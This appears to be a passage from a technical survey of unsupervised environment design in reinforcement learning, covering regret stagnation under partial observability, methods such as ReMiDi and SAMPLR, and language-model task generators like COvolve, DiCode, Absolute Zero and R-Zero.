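Both students follow a minimax regret policy, although the second is far more useful. The rule ranks them equally, so which one training produces depends on chance and the student's starting point.

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) still states the theorem that a minimax regret student succeeds wherever success is possible. The theorem assumes that a single policy can succeed on every solvable level. No policy can reliably solve both T-mazes, so the T-maze example does not contradict the theorem.

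The guarantee against goal misgeneralization weakens for the same reason. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended their second theorem to students with a limited view, and the bound on lost return became ε plus a gap. The gap is the smallest worst-case regret any policy can achieve over all levels, minus the smallest average regret any policy can achieve on the levels the student will face. If those levels are all ordinary mazes, and one policy could play them all perfectly, the gap is 1.0 − 0 = 1.0. The bound is then uninformative, because the return on an ordinary maze is never more than 0.9.

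A hidden fact leaves no irreducible regret if the same action is best whatever that fact turns out to be, as *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) explains in a more general setting. For example, two T-mazes with the goal on the left would cause no difficulty, even if they differed in many other ways that the student could not see.

### Fixing what the student has settled and moving on

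Beukman and colleagues proposed a stricter rule, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret. It starts from an ordinary minimax regret policy and improves it on the levels that the teacher has neglected:

1. The teacher and student play the usual game until they reach an equilibrium. In the example, the teacher shows only T-mazes and the student guesses.
2. The rule fixes the student's behaviour in every situation that can arise when it plays those levels, and removes the levels from the teacher's choices.
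3. The teacher and student play for regret again on the remaining levels. The student may change its behaviour only in situations that step 2 did not fix, so it now learns to solve ordinary mazes.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the teacher has used every level.

The student's regret on the earlier levels stays the same, because its behaviour there cannot change. Each round either lowers its largest regret on the remaining levels or leaves it unchanged, because the student can always keep its previous policy. The final policy is therefore still a minimax regret policy.

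However, the final policy may not have the smallest possible worst-case regret on those later levels. An ordinary maze might produce the same observations as a T-maze for the first several steps. The student then has to make the same opening moves in both, even if different moves would work better in the ordinary maze.

The final policy is called "Bayesian" because the student acts, in every situation it can reach, as if it held some belief about which level it was in, updated that belief by Bayes's rule as it observed more, and chose the best action given the belief.

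The simpler approach of minimising regret afresh at each point in an episode fails, as a betting example from Beukman and colleagues shows. A student in either level A or level B receives a signal that identifies the level correctly 99% of the time, then bets $100 on which level it is in. Following the signal earns $98 on average in either level. A student that knew the level would earn $100, so the regret is only $2.

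Now suppose the student reconsiders after receiving signal A. Level B is still possible, and a wrong bet there has a regret of $200. If the student then minimises its worst-case regret, regardless of how likely each level is, it bets on either level with equal probability. It does the same after signal B. Its average winnings fall to zero and its worst-case regret rises from $2 to $100. Keeping the behaviour that the student has already settled on unchanged avoids this problem.

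The training method based on this rule is ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions). It can use various kinds of teacher, but Beukman and colleagues built their version on robust PLR. The student first trains for 1,000 iterations with an ordinary buffer of high-regret levels, and then ReMiDi starts a second buffer. To test each candidate level for the second buffer, ReMiDi replays the student's actions from that level on the levels in the first buffer. If one of those levels produces the same observations throughout, the student could not tell it apart from the candidate, so ReMiDi rejects the candidate.

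If the observations differ at some point, the level can enter the new buffer, but the student learns only from the part of the episode after the observations first differ. After another 1,000 iterations, ReMiDi starts a third buffer, and so on. In the mazes, it used four buffers of 256 levels each.

ReMiDi approximates the theory in several ways. It moves to the next buffer after a set amount of training, whether or not the teacher and student have reached an equilibrium. It also trains one network throughout, so learning a new maze can change the network's behaviour in a T-maze, even though ReMiDi never trains it on the shared part again.

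### Guessing games in mazes, levers and robots

Beukman and colleagues compared ReMiDi with robust PLR and with a version of PLR that selected levels with low return, as a minimax adversary would. They gave robust PLR the true regret where they could calculate it, so that poor estimates could not explain its failures.

A small game with six levels, two actions and one step per episode shows the effect most directly. When each level had its own observation, robust training for minimax regret brought the regret to zero on all six. In a second version, the levels formed three pairs, and the student could not tell apart the two levels in a pair. The teacher soon showed only the pair with the largest rewards, where regret could not fall below 1. On another pair, choosing actions in the right proportions could have reduced the student's worst-case regret to 0.175. Ordinary training did not reach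 the lowest possible regret on the neglected pairs, but ReMiDi did on all three.

In the T-maze experiment, the random generator made T-mazes half the time and ordinary mazes with up to 25 wall blocks the other half. The walls around each T-maze varied where the student could not see them, so the buffer could fill with T-mazes that had different layouts but were identical to the student. Robust PLR trained its students almost entirely on T-mazes, and they did poorly on unseen ordinary mazes. ReMiDi started with T-mazes, then rejected further ones as indistinguishable from those in its first buffer, and its students solved more of the test mazes.

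A second maze experiment replaced the T-mazes with blindfolded levels, in which the student's view was blank. Robust PLR again trained almost exclusively on the levels with irreducible regret. Its students still solved many of the test mazes, though fewer than ReMiDi's. The harm from stagnation therefore depends on how well skills learned on the stagnant levels transfer to other levels.

The clearest result came from a game with 64 levers, only one of which is correct. On some levels the student sees which lever is correct, and earns 1 for pulling it and −1 for pulling any other. On the rest the answer is hidden and the rewards are ten times as large. Guessing on a hidden level earns an average of 10 × (1/64) − 10 × (63/64), or about −9.7, against a best possible 10, so the regret is about 19.7. On a visible level, regret is at most 2, even if the student always pulls a wrong lever.

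Robust PLR therefore trained its students almost entirely on levels where the answer was hidden. On those levels, its students and ReMiDi's did equally well, succeeding about once in 64 attempts. When the answer was visible, ReMiDi's students were always right, while robust PLR's failed because they had hardly ever practised reading it.

The last experiment used four simulated robots. On some levels the robot had to walk forward while the level altered the strength of its movements. On others it had to guess which action was correct, and it gained or lost 10,000 points. The table gives the average return on walking without disturbances, with standard deviations over ten training runs in brackets.

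| Robot | Robust PLR | Minimax adversary | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 (2) | −49 (4) | 257 (35) |
| HalfCheetah | −19 (14) | −16 (3) | 321 (16) |
| Hopper | 67 (19) | 86 (15) | 193 (2) |
| Walker | 126 (68) | 148 (67) | 344 (21) |

ReMiDi's advantage is large on every robot, but so is the incentive to train on the guessing levels, because a reward of 10,000 points exceeds anything the robot could earn by walking for 100 steps. These results confirm that stagnation happens when irreducible regret is large, and that removing indistinguishable levels solves it. They don't show how often stagnation would happen in an environment that wasn't built to cause it. The baselines also didn't include domain randomization, which would have given the T-maze student an ordinary maze half the time.

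### How common stagnation is

Beukman and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the environments to have irreducible regret, and that stagnation had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. They give two reasons why it had not. First, in some environments one policy can do well on every level, so little regret is irreducible. Second, the usual scores measure regret so imperfectly that the teacher does not settle on the levels with the highest true regret. They expect stagnation to matter more as regret estimates improve and environments become more complex.

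Poor regret estimates do not always protect the student, though. Suppose a student guesses in a T-maze and correctly predicts an average return of 0. After one lucky success, its highest return on that maze is 1, so maximum Monte Carlo scores the maze at 1, which equals its true regret. An ordinary maze that the student has never solved scores at most 0, provided that the student's predicted returns there are not negative. The estimate would here favour the T-maze even more strongly than true regret does.

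ReMiDi is difficult to use in practice mainly because it requires knowing which sequences of observations and actions can occur on a given set of levels. Beukman and colleagues could check this exactly because their environments were deterministic. In an environment with chance events, the designer could include the random seed in the definition of a level, or train a model to estimate how likely a sequence is on the earlier levels. The full procedure might also need as many rounds as there are levels, which is why the experiments stopped after two or four.

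Giving the teacher an entropy bonus, or slowing its learning, would keep some ordinary mazes in training. Beukman and colleagues accept that this could improve results, but point out that the teacher would still waste much of the student's training on levels that cannot teach it anything.

*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* cites regret stagnation as one of the reasons for replacing regret with learnability. Learnability alone does not solve the T-maze problem, because whether it avoids stagnation there depends on how the student guesses. A student that turns each way half the time has a success rate of ½ in both T-mazes, so both have a learnability of 0.25, the highest possible value. A student that always turns left always solves one T-maze and never the other, so both have a learnability of 0.

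In 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggested that a refinement like that of Beukman and colleagues could restore their own guarantee under partial observation. Their experiments did not test this, because the students could see the whole maze.

### What a curriculum teaches about hidden facts

A hidden fact can also cause trouble when the teacher keeps showing a wide range of levels. A student that cannot see the fact has to act on how likely it is, which it learns from its training levels. A teacher that chooses some levels more often than others can therefore teach the student the wrong probability.

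Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, describe a car that learns to drive on roads where ice is rare and hard to see. If the teacher often chooses icy roads because they are difficult, the car may learn to drive slowly even in good weather. The curriculum has changed how often the student meets each condition, which they call curriculum-induced covariate shift. The shift does no harm if the car can see the ice, because it can then respond to the actual road instead of guessing.

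They tested the idea in a game where the student passes through up to eight rooms and then must eat either an apple or a banana, without knowing which one is correct. A correct apple gives a reward of 3 and a correct banana gives 10. The apple is correct on 70% of levels in the real distribution, so always choosing the banana is better, with an average reward of 0.3 × 10 = 3.0 compared with 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 for the apple. But if the teacher makes the apple correct on 90% of training levels, the averages become 1.0 for the banana and 2.7 for the apple, and the student learns to choose the apple.

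A regret-based teacher tends to keep changing these proportions. When the student chooses bananas, its regret is 3 on levels where the apple is correct and 0 on the others. Once it switches to apples, its regret is 10 on levels where the banana is correct. In the experiment, robust PLR kept shifting between apple levels and banana levels, and its students did worse than those trained on random levels.

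The simplest remedy lets the teacher choose the rooms but draws the correct fruit at its real frequency. This worked in the fruit game because the hidden fact, which fruit is correct, matters only at the final choice. But if the hidden fact were whether a road is icy, the same remedy would stop the teacher from giving the student extra practice on ice.

The method that Jiang and colleagues proposed, Sample-Matched PLR or SAMPLR, keeps the extra practice but corrects what the student learns from it. At each step on a replayed track, it does the following:

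1. A second simulator copies the car's exact position and motion.
2. It redraws the ice on the track, using the real frequency of ice and what the car has encountered so far.
3. It applies the student's chosen action there, and the student learns from the resulting reward and next state.

The teacher's track thus determines which situations the student gets into, and the second simulator determines what usually happens next. Under the theory's assumptions, the student learns the best response to each situation given the real frequency of ice, including situations that are rare in ordinary driving.

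Jiang and colleagues tested this on the Formula One circuits from their earlier racing experiments. Any tile could have invisible ice with no grip. In the real distribution, ice covered about 6% of tiles on average. When it covered 40%, SAMPLR's students averaged 195 points, compared with 75 for the simpler remedy, in which the teacher had no control over the ice, and 43 for robust PLR. At the real frequency, SAMPLR and the simpler remedy scored about the same, at 616 and 618, so the extra practice on ice had not made SAMPLR's students too cautious.

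Robust PLR's students had the opposite problem from the car in the opening example. They trained on less ice than students on random tracks, probably because regret rises with the best achievable return, which is higher on a clear track. Their average at the real frequency of ice was 543, the lowest of the four methods.

SAMPLR needs the hidden fact's real-world frequency and a simulator that can jump to any state. It also assumes that the teacher shows every kind of level that can occur, at least occasionally. Beukman and colleagues object that a regret-based teacher may not, since at equilibrium in the T-maze example it never shows an ordinary maze.

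### Levels outside the intended task

Minimax regret protects against the worst level the generator can build, whether or not the designer cares about that level. *DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) describes a small navigation task in which the student sees only the tiles next to it and has to follow blue tiles to the goal. A generator that placed tiles freely would also build solvable mazes in which the blue tiles led away from the goal. A student that followed them would have high regret there, so the teacher would train it on mazes that contradict the intended task.

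A student trained only on a small set of genuine levels may memorise them. Garcin and colleagues tested this with 200 levels from each of the Procgen video games. When students had trained on uniformly sampled levels, a simple classifier given their networks' internal activity could identify which of the 200 levels they were playing 49% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Prioritising levels with large prediction errors, as the original PLR did, reduced the classifier's accuracy to 35%.

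One remedy, data-regularised environment design, starts with a limited sample of levels from the intended task. It trains a generative model on them to produce similar levels, then chooses among the original and generated levels according to the student's progress. The extra levels make memorising harder, and the model keeps them close to the intended task. In a grid-world navigation task, students trained this way earned 1.2 times the return of those trained with the next best method on unseen levels, and two to three times as much on harder versions of the task.

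The improvement depends on the designer supplying examples of the levels that matter, which unsupervised environment design normally does not require. If the examples leave out a rare but important kind of level, the generative model is unlikely to produce it.

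## 2025 and 2026: Language models as designers of levels and tasks

A teacher that places walls can vary only the features its designers chose in advance. A language model, which is trained on large amounts of text, can write the rules of a level as code or pose a problem in words. It can add locked doors, change how much damage a monster does, or invent a new puzzle.

This greatly enlarges the space of levels but also adds ways for a level to be useless. A program may crash, or run but set an unreachable goal. A question may have two reasonable answers, or come with a wrong one. A sealed maze only wastes training time, but a wrong answer trains the student to make a mistake. A teacher that writes its own tasks therefore needs to check that each task is valid as well as measure its difficulty.

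### A minimax teacher with a solvability check

Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *COvolve*, use OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to write both the environments and the policies that act in them. The policies are ordinary Python programs, not neural networks. The experiments cover mazes with keys and doors, a flat arena where a disc has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, and the driving simulator CARLA. Each round has four steps:

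1. The language model writes several altered versions of an earlier policy. COvolve tests them on the latest environment and keeps the best.
2. COvolve runs every stored policy on every stored environment and records the success rates, averaged over 100 episodes.
3. It calculates the mixture of policies whose lowest success rate over the stored environments is as high as possible.
4. The language model writes several altered versions of the latest environment. COvolve keeps the one on which the mixture succeeds least.

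At the start of each episode, the agent draws one policy from the mixture. An invented example with two policies and two environments shows why a mixture can help.

| Policy | Success in A | Success in B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Policy 2 | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| Policy 1 a third of the time, policy 2 otherwise | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The teacher in step 4 is a minimax adversary, so it would select an unsolvable environment if there were even one. Every mixture in step 3 would then have a worst case of zero, and COvolve could not use the worst case to choose between them.

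Sygkounas and colleagues prevent this with checks that the language model is not allowed to change. In the mazes, a search looks for a route to the goal, taking keys and doors into account, and the program tries up to 1,000 layouts until one passes. In the arena, the search uses a map on which each obstacle is enlarged by the disc's radius, so a gap counts only if the disc fits through it. The safeguards in CARLA rely more on restrictions. The instructions forbid buses and trucks that might block the road and require at least one feasible way to drive. Another mechanism gets stalled traffic moving again.

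If the check is reliable and a perfect policy would succeed every time in every accepted environment, this minimax teacher makes the same choices as one rewarded for regret. The second condition is plausible in the mazes and the arena, where the policy can see the whole layout. In CARLA, the policy sees only part of the traffic, and other drivers may brake suddenly or run red lights. If some collisions are unavoidable, the teacher can lower the success rate by making them more common, although they add no regret.

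The experiments do not include a version without the checks, so they do not show how often GPT-5.2 would have built an impossible environment or how much damage this would have done. Sygkounas and colleagues acknowledge that a language model without such constraints can produce infeasible environments, and suggest minimax regret for future work as a more principled way to control difficulty.

A solvable environment can still be too hard. If every new policy fails in it, they all score zero, and COvolve cannot rank them by how close they came to succeeding. Making small changes reduces this risk, and in CARLA the instructions allow only one structural change at a time. The language model consistently failed to write a successful policy for the hardest environment in each domain without first going through the easier ones.

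Difficulty also depends on the kind of student. The best maze policy was a planning program that searched for a complete sequence of moves, including picking up keys and opening doors, and replanned after every step. Two standard reinforcement learning methods never succeeded in either of the two later mazes they were tested on, so they would have learned nothing from the same mazes that helped the language model improve its programs.

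The next table shows average returns in environments not used in training for the latest policy alone, an equal mixture of all stored policies, and the mixture from step 3. The maximum return is 1.

| Test environment | Latest policy | Equal mixture | COvolve's mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with six rooms | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Maze with a locked room | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Maze with a door and key | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
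| New town in CARLA | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.71 |

These figures come from only two runs of the whole process. The mazes were much easier than those COvolve had built, and the latest policy already solved them. In the new town, the standard deviations were 0.09 for the latest policy and 0.05 for COvolve's mixture, so the difference between 0.62 and 0.71 is weak evidence. The mixture was more useful for preserving old skills. In the main run, the latest policy did worse in some earlier environments, while the mixture maintained its performance as the number of environments grew.

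### Choosing programs by learnability

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* keeps a neural network as the student and uses a language model only to design the levels. Its method, DiCode, aims to train the student for the full version of Craftax, the open-ended survival game. The language model can change the starting position, equipment, terrain, monster strength and conditions for entering new floors. It also sets a goal, such as making iron armour. The game engine stays the same, so the model can rearrange and adjust existing mechanics but cannot invent new ones.

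DiCode builds new levels from earlier ones, called parents:

1. It looks for levels that the student solves at least half the time and whose existing variants it solves less than a quarter of the time. From these it chooses a parent with probability proportional to learnability, p(1 − p).
2. The language model receives the parent's description and the student's results, including those in the full game, and describes a new level.
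3. The model turns the description into a program.
4. The student plays a short trial. DiCode discards the program if it does not compile or crashes.
5. The student trains on new levels, old levels and the full game, which always receives 20% of the simulation steps.

DiCode therefore chooses a parent with a 50% success rate about 2.8 times as often as one with a 90% success rate. A parent remains eligible even if all its variants are too hard, which gives the language model another chance to write an easier variant.

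The short trial checks that a program runs, but not that anyone can reach its goal. DiCode detects an unsolvable level only through the student's failures, which give the level a learnability of zero. Such a level cannot become a parent and has a low priority for replay, but the student has already spent time on it. When DiCode adds ten new levels, they take 53% of the simulation steps. If the new levels share those steps equally, each impossible one would waste about 5% of the total.

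About 60% of the generated programs passed the trial. DiCode requested 12 programs at a time to fill ten places, and on average it filled about 71% of the places. This share stayed stable over 75 rounds of generation, so the code did not become less reliable as the levels developed. The share does not measure how many levels were solvable. None of the ablations (experiments that remove or change one part of a method) drops the trial.

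A student can also fail a level because it ignores the goal and pursues the many small rewards that Craftax gives for actions such as eating and collecting wood. The language model would then receive a low success rate and might wrongly make the level easier. To prevent this, DiCode adds a bonus for reaching the goal, normally twice the student's recent average return in the full game.

The researchers acknowledge that learnability can still favour levels that depend on chance. Programs make this problem harder to notice because each one generates a new layout every episode. Suppose half of a program's layouts are impossible and the student already solves all the others. The student's success rate is 50%, which gives the program the maximum learnability even though the student has nothing left to learn from it. The researchers suggest also measuring how fast the success rate changes, since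 the rate would stay constant on such a program.

The average success rate on DiCode's training levels stayed near 50% throughout training. A good curriculum should produce this rate, but levels governed by chance could produce it too, so the results in the full game are better evidence that the student was learning. After 2 billion steps, DiCode's eight students averaged a return of 48.6 over 1,024 unseen worlds, compared with 41.6 for the strongest baseline. They made iron armour in 47% of episodes, compared with 15% for the best baseline, and defeated gnome warriors in 15%, which the baselines' students never did.

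The strongest baseline was ordinary training on random worlds, not prioritized level replay or Sampling For Learnability. Those two methods could select only among random seeds, which change the terrain but not the equipment or rules. The comparison therefore tests DiCode's larger space of levels more than its use of learnability. The ablations separate the two to some extent:

| Version | Mean return in Craftax |
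|---|---|
| Full DiCode | 48.6 |
| Parents chosen at random | 46.4 |
| Smallest of three language models | 44.4 |
| Language model sets only the goal | 42.8 |
| Language model receives no parent level or student results | 41.1 |

Choosing parents at random lowered the average only modestly, but success against gnome warriors fell from 15% to under 1%. Most of the overall gain disappeared when the language model could not change the starting conditions or rules, or when it had no information about the student's performance.

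DiCode's better results also took more time, about 32 hours per run compared with 9 for ordinary training on the same hardware. Nearly half of DiCode's time went into compiling the new programs. Both methods ran for the same number of simulation steps, so the results do not show which would do better in the same number of hours.

### Problems that Python can check

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains one language model both to propose programming tasks and to solve them. This resembles asymmetric self-play, but when proposing a task, the model does not have to solve it first. Python checks that the task works and supplies the answer.

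Each task involves a program, an input and its output. The solver may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or reconstruct the program from examples. Training started with one trivial program, which returned its input unchanged.

Before accepting a task, the system runs the program in Python to check that it produces an output without an error. The system also bans certain packages that could cause harm and runs the program twice to check that the outputs match. Two runs cannot rule out randomness, since a program that outputs the result of a fair coin flip would pass this test half the time.

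The solver then attempts the task several times. If its success rate is p, the proposer's reward for a valid task is

Reward = 0 if p = 0 or p = 1

Reward = 1 − p otherwise

The reward is therefore 0 when the success rate is 0 or 1, and 0.5 when it is 0.5. Invalid proposals receive a penalty. This discourages broken tasks more strongly than PAIRED discourages sealed mazes, for which the teacher's reward is zero.

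Zhao and colleagues describe the reward as favouring moderate difficulty, but the formula pays most at the lowest success rate above zero. With eight attempts, one success earns 0.875 and four earn 0.5. In practice, a very hard task often earns nothing because all the attempts fail. If the solver's true success rate is p and it makes n attempts, the average reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

The last term is the probability that every attempt fails. When that happens, the proposer gets no reward instead of a reward of 1. The table shows the effect with eight attempts.

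| True success rate | Formula with the exact rate | Average reward with eight attempts | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average reward peaks at a success rate of about 26%. With 64 attempts, the peak moves to about 6%, because the solver is more likely to succeed at least once on a hard task. The number of attempts therefore affects how difficult the tasks become.

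Zhao and colleagues call this a learnability reward, but learnability targets medium difficulty. On any task that a perfect solver would always complete, their formula instead equals the true regret as long as the solver's success rate is above zero. If the solver always fails such a task, the true regret is 1 but the proposer receives no reward.

Checking answers by running code still leaves some tasks ambiguous. Suppose the solver has to reconstruct a program that turns 1 into 1 and 2 into 4. It might square the number, or multiply it by 3 and subtract 2. Both rules fit, but the first turns 3 into 9 and the second turns it into 7. Running the proposer's program gives its outputs but doesn't show whether the examples identify the program. To reduce this problem, the proposer writes a message describing the program, and the solver sees the message with half of the examples. Python also tests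 the solver's program on the hidden examples. The message is unrestricted, however, so a vague one could still make the solver guess.

Tasks that ask for an input are easier to judge fairly, because Python can run the program on the solver's input and compare the outputs. Several inputs may give the same output, and any of them counts as correct, so the solver does not need to guess the one the proposer used.

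Training with Absolute Zero improved the model's results on tests written by people. Starting from a version of Qwen2.5-7B specialised in programming, it raised the overall average from 40.2 to 50.4 and the mathematics score from 23.9 to 39.1. The best earlier model in the comparison averaged 48.6 after training on 57,000 curated examples, but it started from the general version of Qwen2.5-7B. Absolute Zero reached 46.8 from that general version, so its lead depended on starting from the programming version.

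The proposer's reward accounted for a small part of the gain. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and let the current model propose tasks without training it to propose better ones, the general version still improved from 39.8 to 45.4, which is 80% of the improvement under the full method. Removing past tasks from the proposer's instructions did more harm, lowering the result to 43.8, perhaps because the new tasks were less varied. These ablations all kept Python as the judge, so they do not measure how much its checks contributed.

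### When agreement replaces a correct answer

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains two separate copies of a language model, a Challenger that sets problems and a Solver that answers them. It starts without any tasks or labels written by people. The Challenger is rewarded for problems near the limit of the Solver's ability, so it targets difficulty rather than regret.

A system without labels or a program to calculate the answers needs another way to judge them. It can ask the solver the same question several times and treat the most common answer as correct. If a is the share of attempts that give this answer, a simple reward for medium difficulty is

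Reward = 1 − 2 × |a − ½|

This gives 0 when a is 0 or 1 and the maximum of 1 when a is ½. But a cannot be 0, because the most common answer always has at least one vote.

Agreement among a solver's answers does not show that they are correct. For example, "How many months have 28 days?" can mean at least 28 days, which is true of all 12 months, or exactly 28 days, which is true of one month in an ordinary year. If the solver gives each answer half the time, the question earns the highest possible reward even though the solver understands both readings. The next table compares this case with others, using ten attempts per question.

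| Question | Solver's answers | Agreement | Proposer's reward | Answer used for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 correct | 100% | 0 | Correct |
| Hard but clear | 5 correct, 5 different errors | 50% | 1 | Correct |
| Ambiguous | 5 for each reading | 50% | 1 | Either reading |
| Invites a common mistake | 5 with the same error, 3 correct, 2 other errors | 50% | 1 | Wrong |
| Meaningless | 10 different answers | 10% | 0.2 | Arbitrary |

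The three questions with 50% agreement get the same reward, but only the hard but clear one is useful for training. Limiting training to questions within a certain range of agreement would not help, because it would keep or remove all three.

The solver may eventually settle on one reading of an ambiguous question, since training rewards it for giving the most common answer. Agreement then rises, and the proposer is no longer rewarded for that question. In the maze with the randomly opening door, by contrast, learnability never falls. But the proposer can write another ambiguous question, and the solver would then learn which readings are most common among its own answers without becoming better at reasoning.

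The search for medium difficulty can also make the labels less accurate. Suppose a question has two plausible answers, one of them correct, and the solver votes nine times. If each vote is correct with probability 0.9, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time. This falls to about 73% at 0.6 and 50% at 0.5. A proposer that gets better at finding questions that split the votes evenly would therefore produce less reliable labels. The problem is smaller when wrong answers vary, because the correct answer can then be the most common one even with only half the votes.

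If Absolute Zero's formula used agreement instead of correctness, a meaningless question with ten different answers would earn 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, more than the 0.5 for a useful question with 50% agreement. A reward based on regret makes sense only if someone can establish that a better answer exists.

A model can still improve overall despite these weaknesses. Huang and colleagues report that R-Zero raised the scores of Qwen3-4B-Base by 6.49 points on mathematics tests and 7.54 points on general reasoning tests. The larger Qwen3-8B-Base improved by 3.81 points in general domains after three rounds, according to their project page. These gains show that, on these tests, the useful training outweighed any harmful training, but they do not show how many of the generated questions were clear or correctly labeled.

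### Search engines, tools and judges

Later systems add other ways to check or improve answers. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a proposer and solver that use a search engine. The proposer writes questions and answers that require different numbers of search steps, and its reward for simple questions shrinks as the solver improves. Both start from the same language model and train without human-written questions or answers, but they can draw on outside documents. A document may support the proposed answer without showing that it is the only one, so unsupported claims are easier to catch through search than ambiguous questions.

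*Agent0* also trains two agents from the same base model and lets them use tools over several steps. It criticises earlier methods for depending on what the model can already do and for using only one round of interaction. A tool such as a calculator can correct an arithmetic error that all the solver's attempts share, but it cannot determine what an unclear question means.

*G-Zero* (2026) extends self-play to open-ended generation, such as writing tasks with no single correct answer. Counting identical answers would be a poor test here because two good essays may share hardly a sentence. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the challenger and solver. Unlike a simple vote, a judge can reject a question as unclear even when the solver's answers split evenly. But if the judge has the same misconceptions as the solver, it may accept the same wrong answers.
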